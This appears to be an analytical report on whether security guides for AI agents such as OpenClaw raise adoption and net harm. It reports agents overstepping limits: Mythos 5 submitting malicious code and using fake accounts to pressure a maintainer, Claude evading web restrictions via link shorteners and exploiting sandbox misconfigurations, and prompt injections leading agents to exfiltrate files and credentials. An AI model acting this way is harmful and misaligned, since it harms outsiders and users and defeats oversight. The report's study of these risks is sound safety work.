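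An "ask me first" rule is a problem for guide writers because it feels cautious but postpones the decision. In the simulation, a "never" rule for private data would have stopped every intrusion without blocking any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

### How much care is there to lose?

Whether it matters that people relax depends on how much harm their vigilance was preventing. In an invented example, two users have agents that each attempt 100 dangerous actions a year. The first user reviews prompts about as well as Anthropic's testers and catches 14, so 86 go through. The second is unusually careful and catches 90, so 10 go through. Both then install a sandbox that stops 80% of dangerous actions, and they stop reviewing anything. Each user now has 20 dangerous actions go through, which is far fewer than before for the first user but twice as many for the second.

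In general, someone who gives up oversight completely is worse off only if they used to catch a larger share of dangerous actions than the sandbox stops. This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same and that each does equal damage. For a user like the testers, almost any working sandbox would stop at least as large a share as they caught. The first user could give the agent about four times as much risky work before returning to the original 86.

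The second user is more worrying, partly because careful people may be the most likely to read a security guide. They also have the most room to become less careful, like the cautious companies in Trammell's model. A guide can reduce the danger by telling them which checks the sandbox replaces and which are still needed. For example, reviewing every file edit may be pointless in a disposable virtual machine, but reading an email before the agent sends it is just as useful as before.

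Most of the research on agents therefore suggests that the intensity effect is real but probably cancels only part of the benefit of a strong technical barrier. It could cancel much more of the benefit of advice that depends on the user's attention.

### Would safeguards bring in new users?

Among studies of OpenClaw, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates who had never used OpenClaw tried it on five tasks, including finding a deadline in a folder of documents and emailing a professor. Afterwards, they strongly agreed that they would use it in future "with the right safeguards" (an average of 4.45 out of 5). They also tended to agree that they were comfortable with it only in a sandbox or another low-risk setting (4.00) and would hesitate to connect real personal accounts (3.85).

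If students like these mean what they say, good safeguards would lead more of them to use OpenClaw, and a guide to setting up those safeguards might too. But the researchers didn't vary the safeguards, and few people would disagree with a statement that already assumes the *right* ones. None of the 20 students ruled out using OpenClaw, even though 18 thought it riskier than a chatbot, so some might have used it without any safeguards.

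The students also wanted more supervision than people tend to keep up. OpenClaw sent the email to the professor without showing it to them first, and all 20 named this as a risk. On average, they rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for that task, and at 2.85 or less for the others. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused, but after a few hundred emails, that student might well approve them without reading them.

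None of these studies measures whether published advice brings in new users. The usage data cover people who had already installed an agent, and the experiments cover people researchers recruited to try one. Neither includes, for example, someone who reads Microsoft's post about OpenClaw and then decides whether to install it.

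## Does the advice work, and who is harmed when it fails?

The usual precautions can protect an agent's owner fairly well if the owner sets up several of them and leaves them on. Many owners don't, and some of the precautions don't protect anyone else. An agent on a spare computer can't read its owner's private files, but it can still harm other people. In 2026, models made by Anthropic sent a false tip to the police and tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software.

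The break-even formula needs figures for effectiveness and compliance, but no study appears to have compared incident rates between people who follow a guide and people who don't. The evidence on effectiveness comes mostly from simulated attacks and incident reports.

### What each precaution prevents

| Precaution | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or sandbox | Damage to files outside it, and theft of them | Damage to files the owner shares with it, and anything the agent does online |
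| Limited credentials | Misuse of accounts the agent can't reach | Misuse of the accounts it can reach |
| Restricted network | Sending stolen data to most outside addresses | Leaks through approved sites, and deleted files |
| Vetted add-ons | Known malware | Add-ons that look harmless or change later, and hostile text that they fetch |
| Human approval | Actions that the user can see are harmful | Actions that look routine |

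*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 42% of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets. Confining the agent to that folder with a sandbox should have prevented most of that harm. A sandbox would have done little in the other 58%, where the agent damaged the work it had been given. Backups would have helped there, but 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in some permanent loss. These figures probably understate the value of sandboxes, because the accidents they prevent aren't reported.

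Isolation has sometimes failed, and Willison (2026) noted a case in July that affected an outside company. Poor configuration may be a more common problem. In the internal evaluations that Anthropic reviewed for *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its models never broke through the sandbox boundary, but they exploited mistakes people had made in setting it up.

Limiting credentials works however badly the agent behaves because, as Anthropic points out, nobody can steal a password from a sandbox that never contained it. Network restrictions are also strong but have gaps. In one attack that an outsider reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because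 Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic has since closed that gap, but any approved site that accepts uploads could create a similar one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

Human approval works best when the user can tell what an action will do. Most people can judge whether to send a particular email. But a command to run a setup script looks routine and can do anything the script contains, as Zhong and colleagues explain, so even a user who reads every prompt will miss some dangers. (Approval fatigue means that many users don't read them.)

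Approval also fails when the attacker deceives the user first. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions, and the employee ran it. The prompt included a step for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft, because the instructions came from the user.

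### Can an agent vet its own add-ons?

Advice to install only vetted add-ons depends on reliable vetting. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub and checked by three scanning tools. Of the skills that at least one tool flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool and 0.69% by all three. Some disagreement is natural, because one tool looks for hidden malware and another for suspicious instructions, but a clean result from a single scanner is still weak reassurance.

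*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could spot the danger themselves. The researchers took 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and gave agents ordinary tasks involving those skills, in a sandbox with fake passwords and fake outside services. Even the safest combinations of model and agent software took an unsafe action in about 17% of tasks.

They then wrote a "guard skill", a set of safety instructions that an agent can load, and tested it with four models. Without it, the models took an unsafe action in an average of 34% of tasks. That rate fell only to 31% when the agent could choose whether to load the guard, but to 18% when the guard was always on. An agent that hasn't noticed a danger has little reason to load the guard, and people who haven't noticed one probably have little reason to read a security guide.

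The always-on guard also blocked 22.5% of 40 harmless skills, compared with 1.9% for the optional one. Suppose a user tries 100 skills, two of them risky. The always-on guard would prevent an unsafe action for about one in three such users, but it would block about 22 harmless skills for each user. Many would presumably turn it off. The safety gain may also be smaller in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues based the guard on the same classification of threats as the test.

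### How often attacks succeed

Precautions matter less if the model resists attacks on its own. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in a standard test. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, the success rate was around 5–6%. Even at 0.1%, an attacker who emailed the same prompt injection to 100,000 agents would hijack about 100 of them.

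OpenClaw users may face a higher risk than this. In a study that Zheng and colleagues cite, attacks on a live OpenClaw installation succeeded 24.6% of the time. After the attackers tampered with its skills, its memory or the files that define its identity, they succeeded 64% to 74% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so they can't show how much safer one product is than the other. But they do show that a success rate from one model and one set of attacks is a poor guide to the rate in another setup.

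Attack tests also leave out damage an agent does without an attacker. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. If an agent attempted 30 such actions in a year, about five would go through.

### Do people follow security advice?

In 2009 the computer scientist Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often being sensible, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm from the attacks. He calculated that if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as their total losses from that kind of fraud.

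Some advice on agents, such as setting up a sandbox, should do better by this test because the user does the work once rather than every day. The setup can still seem not worth the effort. Suppose it takes three hours, which the user values at $90, and removes 80% of a 4% yearly chance of losing $1,000. It saves the user an average of $32 a year, so it takes almost three years to pay for itself. If each incident also costs other people $2,000, and the sandbox prevents that loss equally well, the total saving is $96 a year and the setup pays for itself within a year. But $64 of that saving goes to other people, so the user may reasonably decide against it.

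The volume of advice is another obstacle. In 2020 Elissa Redmiles and colleagues found 374 different recommendations in online advice about security and privacy. Experts considered 89% of them effective, but between them named 118 as among the five most important. The lack of agreement about where to start was therefore a bigger problem than bad advice. Readers with little time may well spend it on the easiest steps.

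People who understand the dangers skip precautions too. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. Some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might hold their agents back. One interviewee said, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," and added that they dealt with problems as they came up. Another described an agent that started several thousand helper agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

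These interviewees were deciding how to build agents, and we can't tell from a few striking remarks how many users ignore a guide. But ignorance doesn't seem to be their main problem. In the survey, 81% rated it effective to enforce the most important limits through access controls, sandboxes and human authorisation instead of instructions to the model.

Users may also start with a precaution and then drop it. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes can block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. The agent software may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. One person disabled deletion protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

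Users will probably keep using precautions longer if they get in the way less. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and the user had fewer interruptions. YoloFS still has to ask the user before an agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo a leak.

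### A guide for people without technical training

Zheng and colleagues wrote a guide for nontechnical OpenClaw users. It advises them to run the agent without administrator rights, install add-ons only from the official store, turn on the sandbox, back up files, confirm risky actions, keep passwords and keys out of chats, prepay for the model to limit costs, and update carefully. A companion skill, Aegis4All, scans the installation, scores it out of 100 and helps the user fix problems.

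Ten volunteers who had never worked in computing tried the skill and its instructions. All ten completed the scan and made at least one fix, six made every fix, and the average score rose from 68 to 83. Six of the seven who said they basically understood the instructions made every fix, while none of the three who found them confusing did. The volunteers rated the instructions after the task, though, so failing to finish may have made the instructions seem more confusing.

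Ordinary readers would probably comply at a much lower rate than six in ten, since they have no researcher waiting for them to finish. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether volunteers would have done as well with another guide.

A higher score may not mean much more safety either. On the researchers' own Windows machine, the score rose from 62.5 to 76.5 even though OpenClaw kept running with administrator rights, against the guide's first recommendation. The skill did not create a limited account because the change would have shut the agent down. On their Linux machine, the score rose from 58 to 76, but the fixes they list don't include turning on the sandbox, which was off in the first scan.

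Aegis4All also adds safety rules to the files OpenClaw reads when it starts. Zheng and colleagues checked that the rules were in the files, but they don't report testing whether the agent obeyed them. In 56 of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent had failed to follow its user's instructions. Sometimes a long session had pushed the instructions out of the text available to the model.

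The volunteers showed no obvious overconfidence afterward. Their average rating of their own risk awareness fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5, and some said the exercise had shown them gaps in their knowledge. Their confidence in configuring the agent rose, but only from 2.4 to 2.9. The study didn't record whether they later gave an agent more access, which would have been a better test of risk compensation.

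### A rough estimate of break-even growth

These results only loosely limit break-even growth, the increase in the number of users that would cancel a guide's benefit. In a pessimistic case, a guide cuts its followers' risk by 40%, roughly the share of file accidents that reached beyond the project folder, and only 10% of users follow it. Break-even growth would then be about 4%. In an optimistic case, the guide cuts its followers' risk by 80%, close to auto mode's catch rate, and 60% of users follow it, as in the volunteer study. Break-even growth would then be about 92%.

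If the advice cuts harm by 60% for readers who follow it, and 30% of readers do, adoption could rise by about 22% before total harm increased, but this is only a guess. Most of the uncertainty comes from compliance, which varies sixfold between the two extremes, while effectiveness varies twofold. A guide's publisher could narrow the range considerably by asking a sample of readers after a month which steps they had taken and kept.

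### When the victim isn't the user

Those estimates cover harm to owners. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in its cybersecurity tests had targeted people outside the tests. The agents were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

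In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's coding assistants with a prompt injection. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted, but that was because the human maintainer, who was the intended victim, noticed the malicious code and refused it.

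The conditions were unusual in two ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real systems in other tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

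Milder cases are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user's agent might do. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

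A guide could advise users to tell their agents to leave strangers alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, provide some evidence on how well that might work. They replayed the attack on the maintainer with simulated responses, so nothing reached the real internet. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

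With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with 16, it attacked in every replay. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. A model's sensible answer to a safety question is therefore poor evidence of how it will act during a long task.

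An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. An instruction directly from the user might have worked even better. But three attacks in 25 is far too many for an instruction to be the only protection strangers have.

AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. A spare home computer running OpenClaw with an open internet connection doesn't meet that standard. Blocking the agent's access to the code-hosting site would have protected the maintainer, and so would requiring a person to approve every message, form and code submission. But those steps make an assistant much less useful, and approving outgoing messages mainly benefits other people, so by Herley's reasoning owners are especially likely to skip that step.

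### Why helmets are a poor comparison

Cycling mostly endangers the cyclist, so counting cyclists' injuries captures most of a helmet's effect. Counting only owners' losses from AI agents could be badly misleading, because moving an agent to a spare computer can reduce its owner's losses without making the agent any less dangerous to other people.

Cyclists also do their own steering and can feel when they have taken a corner too fast. An agent chooses many of its own actions, and its owner may never hear from the people it harms, so the owner has little chance to learn from the mistake. Isolating the agent could make this worse, because an owner whose files are safe has less reason to watch what the agent does online. The racing safety rule that put spectators and pit crews in more danger is a closer comparison, although racing drivers can see the people they might hit.

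## Did warnings, bans and setup guides change who ran OpenClaw?

The published figures can't show whether warnings, bans and setup guides changed who ran OpenClaw. The number of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet rose during the warnings of February and March 2026, then fell some time between April and July, when several governments were publishing guidance. But new software often loses users once the excitement fades, and nobody tracked a similar group of people who hadn't seen the advice. OpenClaw is still the best case history available, because many organisations gave advice about it within a few months and internet-scanning companies counted part of its use almost from the start.

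### From hobby project to official guidance

Steinberger released the program on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) dates the first version with a control panel, a web page from which the owner runs the agent, to 5 January. Use grew rapidly at the end of January, while Steinberger was renaming the program from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. He reported two million visitors in one week.

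Warnings began almost at once. The University of Hong Kong's IT service issued an alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, about more than 900 installations that anyone could enter without a password. Steinberger himself wrote that "most non-techies should not install this", according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. By the time Microsoft published its guide on 19 February, the research firm Gartner had urged companies to block OpenClaw, and some employers had banned it.

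Chinese authorities both encouraged and restricted the use of OpenClaw. In early March, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it, and crowds attended installation events outside Tencent's headquarters. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had restricted state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing it on office devices. Bank employees had to declare existing installations, and the restrictions extended to personal phones connected to company networks, according to *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026).

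In May, official advice shifted towards how to run agents. Six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on 1 May. Singapore, which had already issued an advisory, published a deployment guide on 14 May. In June, Microsoft introduced a contained version of OpenClaw for Windows. Four months earlier, the company had written that for most environments the right decision "may be not to deploy it".

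Version 2.0, which is easier to install, came out on 30 August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit in September that found 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and that the developers fixed those that needed action. OpenClaw was evidently still present in workplaces in November, since Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) described it then as a company problem.

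### Who counted what

No public count of installations seems to exist. The nearest substitute is the number of stars on GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code. The project had 247,000 stars on 2 March and later passed 370,000, according to Pochampally and colleagues. But adding a star takes one click, and people rarely remove one, so the total would barely fall if half of all users uninstalled the program.

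Scanning companies count something closer to use by contacting addresses across the internet and looking for replies that identify OpenClaw. Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search for the page titles of control panels. Cruz's employer, Bitsight, scanned the program's usual port (the numbered channel where it accepts connections) every day for 13 days and counted the distinct installations. Techzine reported that a third company, SecurityScorecard, started with page titles and later searched for the panel's icon. CyberDesserts searched Censys's data, and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reported Censys's most recent count.

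| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | more than 30,000 | Bitsight, cumulative |
| Early February | 24,034, then 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, before and after it changed method |
| February peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from Censys's data |
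| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys |
| July | more than 54,000 | Censys |

These figures leave out anyone whose agent accepts connections only from its own computer, which is the safer setup. An owner who closes the port also drops out of the count, even if the agent still reads their email and has the same powers as before. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) points out that an exposed panel isn't necessarily vulnerable.

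One much larger figure deserves little weight. At a security conference in March, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live search of Censys's data and got "almost half a million" installations, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic analysis of OpenClaw's security, repeats a figure of more than 500,000. But CyberDesserts found 63,070 in Censys's data on 31 March. The most likely explanation is that Maor's search was much looser and matched many things besides live copies of OpenClaw.

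### Did the warnings halve exposure?

CyberDesserts argues that warnings, bans and setup guides probably helped change who ran OpenClaw. Its count of 63,070 at the end of March was 53% lower than SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 in February, about six weeks earlier. It attributes the drop to patches, firewalls and owners who chose safer settings after reading the coverage.

The two numbers come from different companies, which makes them hard to compare. Censys's data alone show a rise, from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 two months later and 85,478 a week after that. Those searches weren't identical either, because the January one looked for the program's two earlier names and would have missed any panel already using the new one. But the error would have to be very large for exposure to have halved when the measured count tripled, so exposure probably grew during the period in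 which warnings supposedly cut it.

Censys's OpenClaw count later fell by more than a third between 7 April and July, even though exposure of AI software in general rose by 63% over the nine months to July. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications with a worse record of known flaws than most, grew by 169% over the same nine months, according to Censys's *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026).

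So something particular to OpenClaw seems to have changed, possibly because of the guidance published in May and June. But people may also have got bored, moved to a hosted service, or learned from a friend how to reach the agent through a private network. Some of the fall may also come from how the software was counted, because Censys's final total for exposed AI software in July was about 9% lower than the one in its preview. Even if guidance did cause the fall, we can't tell from the count whether it reduced adoption, because people stopped using OpenClaw, or led existing users to run it more safely, where scanners couldn't detect it.

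### Passwords and the people who removed them

Authentication rates might better show whether the advice worked, since nearly every guide recommends authentication. Nobody appears to have published how the share of installations using it has changed over time. At the end of January, Censys found that most of the panels it could reach required a token, a kind of password.

Much of any improvement since then probably came from changes to the software. The first release under the name OpenClaw, on 30 January, removed the option to run without authentication, so anyone who installed it got this protection whether or not they had read any advice. Cruz was puzzled to find that the number of Moltbot installations, which still allowed the old option, kept growing after the name change.

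A password also protects less than one would expect from the figure. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password. Zheng and colleagues describe a flaw that could cause OpenClaw to send its token to an attacker's server without asking the user.

Conditional advice also seems to have gone wrong in a small case Cruz describes. People who tried to open their control panel from elsewhere on the internet got an error message recommending two safer routes. It added that anyone who "must" stay on an unencrypted connection could change a setting, which switched off one of the protections. That change became one of the two most common workarounds Cruz saw. Meanwhile, online influencers recommended rented cloud servers to their viewers while warning them that the agent had "absolutely no guardrails". Cruz gives no figures for how many people followed either piece of advice,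 and some would have found a workaround anyway.

It is unclear how many exposed users had chosen their network setting, and sources disagree about the default. SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet by default. Censys says it accepted them only from the computer it ran on, and Cruz says the setup process asked the user to choose. If SecurityScorecard is right, many people were exposed because they never checked the setting, and a short guide could help them a great deal. If Censys is right, exposed users had overridden a safeguard to get what they wanted, and another warning would probably help less.

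### Why the dates prove so little

Publicity brought OpenClaw both users and the researchers who wrote about its dangers. Bitsight's count of installations online rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January, just after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked. Any guide published that week would have seemed to cause the rise, whether or not it did.

Suppose that publicity brings 10,000 new users in January, 20,000 in February and 8,000 in March, regardless of what anyone publishes. A guide published on 1 February would seem to have doubled the number of newcomers, and the same guide published on 1 March would seem to have cut it by 60%, though it had no effect in either case. Events also overlapped between late January and mid-March, when OpenClaw users saw two name changes, Gartner's advice, company bans, Microsoft's guide, and Chinese subsidies and restrictions. No count is detailed enough to separate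 their effects.

SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. If the dashboard's past data was archived, it could show in more detail whether exposure changed in the days after each announcement, though it would still miss everyone whose agent is hidden from the internet.

If guides draw people in, installations should rise among the people a guide reached but not among similar people it didn't reach. A translation could provide that comparison. CyberDesserts thinks security coverage was thinner in Chinese than in English, so if a detailed guide appeared in Chinese months after the English original, researchers could check whether installations then rose in China but not elsewhere. Newcomers whose setups matched a guide's unusual choices, such as a particular folder name, would be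 weaker evidence, because they might have already decided to install OpenClaw when they looked for instructions.

If a ban reduced use of OpenClaw, use should fall among the people it covered relative to similar people it didn't cover. China's restrictions would be a good test if anyone could count installations at state and private banks before and after 11 March, but existing scans can't provide those counts. About half of the installations that CyberDesserts found on 31 March were on the cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Those are rented servers, whereas the restrictions mainly concerned office computers and phones. The figure shows that commercial use, which nobody had forbidden, continued.

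Update rates for older software give some idea of how much warnings change behaviour. Censys tracked exposed copies of Jenkins, a tool for programmers, and found that 5% to 9% were updated each month, with little change when researchers disclosed a new flaw. Only about 2% of exposed servers running Cleo's file-transfer software were updated each month until a ransomware gang claimed attacks and the US government listed two of the software's flaws as actively exploited. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers still online had been updated. The effects of the attacks and the official warning can't be separated because they came together, but the contrast with Jenkins suggests that people respond much more to news of attacks than to news of flaws. Exposed OpenClaw users also seem slow to update. In February only a minority were running the latest release, although fixes for several serious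 flaws were available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

### Permission inside organisations

People can install OpenClaw at home without asking anyone, but employees often need approval from a manager, who may later have to justify it. Official guidance can therefore work as permission in the workplace. In its post, Microsoft allows for organisations with a "legitimate requirement" to evaluate OpenClaw and tells security staff how to run an approved pilot. A manager could cite the post to support either approving or refusing a request.

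Bitsight matched exposed installations to the organisations that owned the addresses. Technology companies were the largest group, mostly because cloud firms own the addresses of servers they rent to others, but some addresses belonged to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government. Bitsight's sector data doesn't show whether anyone at those organisations had approved the agent. A company also won't find every case by scanning its own network, because an employee can run OpenClaw on a personal cloud account and connect it to work email.

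Counting approved projects would overstate how much a guide increased use. Suppose 50 employees at a firm run OpenClaw secretly. The firm then adopts an official guide and approves 40 installations on isolated machines, while 20 people continue in secret. Approved use rises from zero to 40, but total use rises only from 50 to 60, and two thirds of it is now isolated. Whether the guide did harm depends on the ten extra users and on how well the isolation works, and the approval records contain neither.

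Companies could fairly easily measure all OpenClaw use on their monitored computers, not only approved use. Microsoft's guide includes a search that lists every monitored computer on which a program with "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot" in its name or command has run in the past 30 days. A company that ran the search each month could see whether use changed after it adopted a ban or a guide. Microsoft might be able to compare many companies at once. However, the search misses personal devices, and a ban could push people onto those.

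### Legal cover

Guidance may also attract organisations if following it protects them in court. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review and otherwise substantially comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the law mostly forbids deliberate misuse of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so it offers little protection to a company sued by a customer whose data was leaked by an employee's agent.

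Another Texas law fits that situation better. Since September 2025, it has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if their security programme met a recognised standard, though they still have to pay for customers' actual losses. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained a defence like the one in the first Texas law, but in 2025 legislators postponed the Act until after the months when OpenClaw spread fastest, so it is unlikely to explain early adoption.

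This kind of legal protection could increase or reduce harm. It rewards firms for taking precautions, which matters because the main weakness of most safer-use guidance is that people don't follow it. It also creates moral hazard, because a firm that expects to pay less for a leak has less reason to avoid the agent. The shield from punitive damages seems fairly safe in this respect, since the firm still pays for the harm it causes. A defence that cancelled the whole claim would be more dangerous, because customers would bear the loss from the firm's decision. A setup guide on a company's blog isn't a recognised standard, though, so managers may find it more useful for winning approval within the firm than for defending it in court.

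### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could recruit adults who are thinking about installing an AI agent and randomly assign them to one of three pages. All three would describe OpenClaw in the same neutral words. The first would contain only that description, the second would add abstinence advice, and the third would add conditional advice. Over the next six months, they would record who installed any agent of this kind (not only OpenClaw, since some people might switch), which settings they chose, what they connected to it, and what went wrong.

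The size of the trial depends mainly on how small a change in installation it has to detect. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ install an agent, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). If 10% of people install an agent without advice and 11% install one with a guide, each group needs about 14,700 people, or about 44,000 across all three groups.

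A smaller trial would suffice if the guide were good enough to offset more growth in adoption. The table shows four possible rises in adoption from a starting rate of 10%. Three are the break-even figures from earlier examples, which used guides of different quality.

| Installation with the guide | Relative rise | What the rise corresponds to | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 5% | Break-even for a weak guide that few follow | 57,800 |
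| 11% | 10% | A modest take-up effect | 14,700 |
| 12.2% | 22% | Break-even in the rough estimate for agents | 3,200 |
| 13.2% | 32% | Break-even for a strong guide | 1,600 |

A trial of fewer than 5,000 people could probably detect a rise in take-up large enough to cancel the benefit of a strong guide. The rise that would cancel a weak guide's benefit is so small that only an enormous trial could detect it.

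Incidents are much harder to study because they are rare. If 10% of a group of 14,700 people install an agent without advice and 4% of those installers have an incident within a year, the group has about 59 incidents. If a guide raised installation to 11% but cut installers' average risk by 24%, a group of the same size would have about 49. Detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 people per group.

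A staged attack would help. With participants' consent, researchers could email each agent a harmless prompt injection, such as an instruction to visit a test page, and record whether the agent followed it. If a quarter of unprotected agents did, roughly the rate in one live test that Zheng and colleagues cite, researchers could detect the same guide's effect with about 21,000 people per group. The staged attack would measure only one danger, so researchers would also need to record what agents did to outsiders, for example by asking participants to share logs of the messages and forms their agents had sent.

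The main comparison has to include everyone assigned to each page, even those who never installed anything. Otherwise, as with helmet laws, a change in who takes part could look like a change in how safely people behave.

People in the no-advice group could still find a guide with a search engine. If a fifth of them did and responded to it as other readers did, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 23,000 people per group instead of 14,700. Because the guides are already public, nobody would lose access to safety advice, which makes the trial easier to defend ethically. The researchers could also send everyone the full guide at the end.

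## How should labs and security advocates word conditional advice?

Conditional advice should probably open by recommending against the agent and tell certain readers to stop there. It should then give everyone else a few steps they can carry out and say plainly what those steps don't prevent. Only the recommendation to give steps has good experimental support. In a large European experiment, people shopped more safely online when a message told them what to do, while a bare warning helped less. Nobody appears to have tested which wording attracts people to AI agents or puts them off.

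### What an undecided reader would learn

An office worker who has heard of OpenClaw but hasn't installed it may look for expert advice. The answer they get depends heavily on whose advice they find first.

Gartner gives the simplest advice, which is to block the tools. In December 2025 its analysts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. (An AI browser is a web browser with an agent built in.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the block was meant to last until companies could manage the risks. Gartner also called the risks of OpenClaw "unacceptable", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), and told companies to "block OpenClaw downloads and traffic immediately", as quoted in the blog post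 *Gartner Says Block OpenClaw. Here's What They Missed*.

Both of those pages turned Gartner's abstinence advice into advice on safer use. Security Boulevard summarised expert opinion as "If you must use OpenClaw, do so only in isolated environments", and the blog post argued that the real question was how to run agents safely. An adviser who only advises against use therefore can't keep setup instructions away from readers, and someone less careful may write them.

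In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, head of security at the cybersecurity firm Sophos, comes close to advising a ban. McKerchar calls OpenClaw "an interesting research project", would run it only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data, and warns that even experienced organisations will struggle to make it both secure and useful. That warning may be the most helpful thing an undecided reader could learn, because it removes the hope of having both.

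Early in its post, Microsoft rules out running OpenClaw on ordinary workstations. But its broader conclusion, that most organisations may do best not to deploy OpenClaw at all, comes near the end, after the setup advice and a long series of search queries for security staff, and many readers will stop before reaching it.

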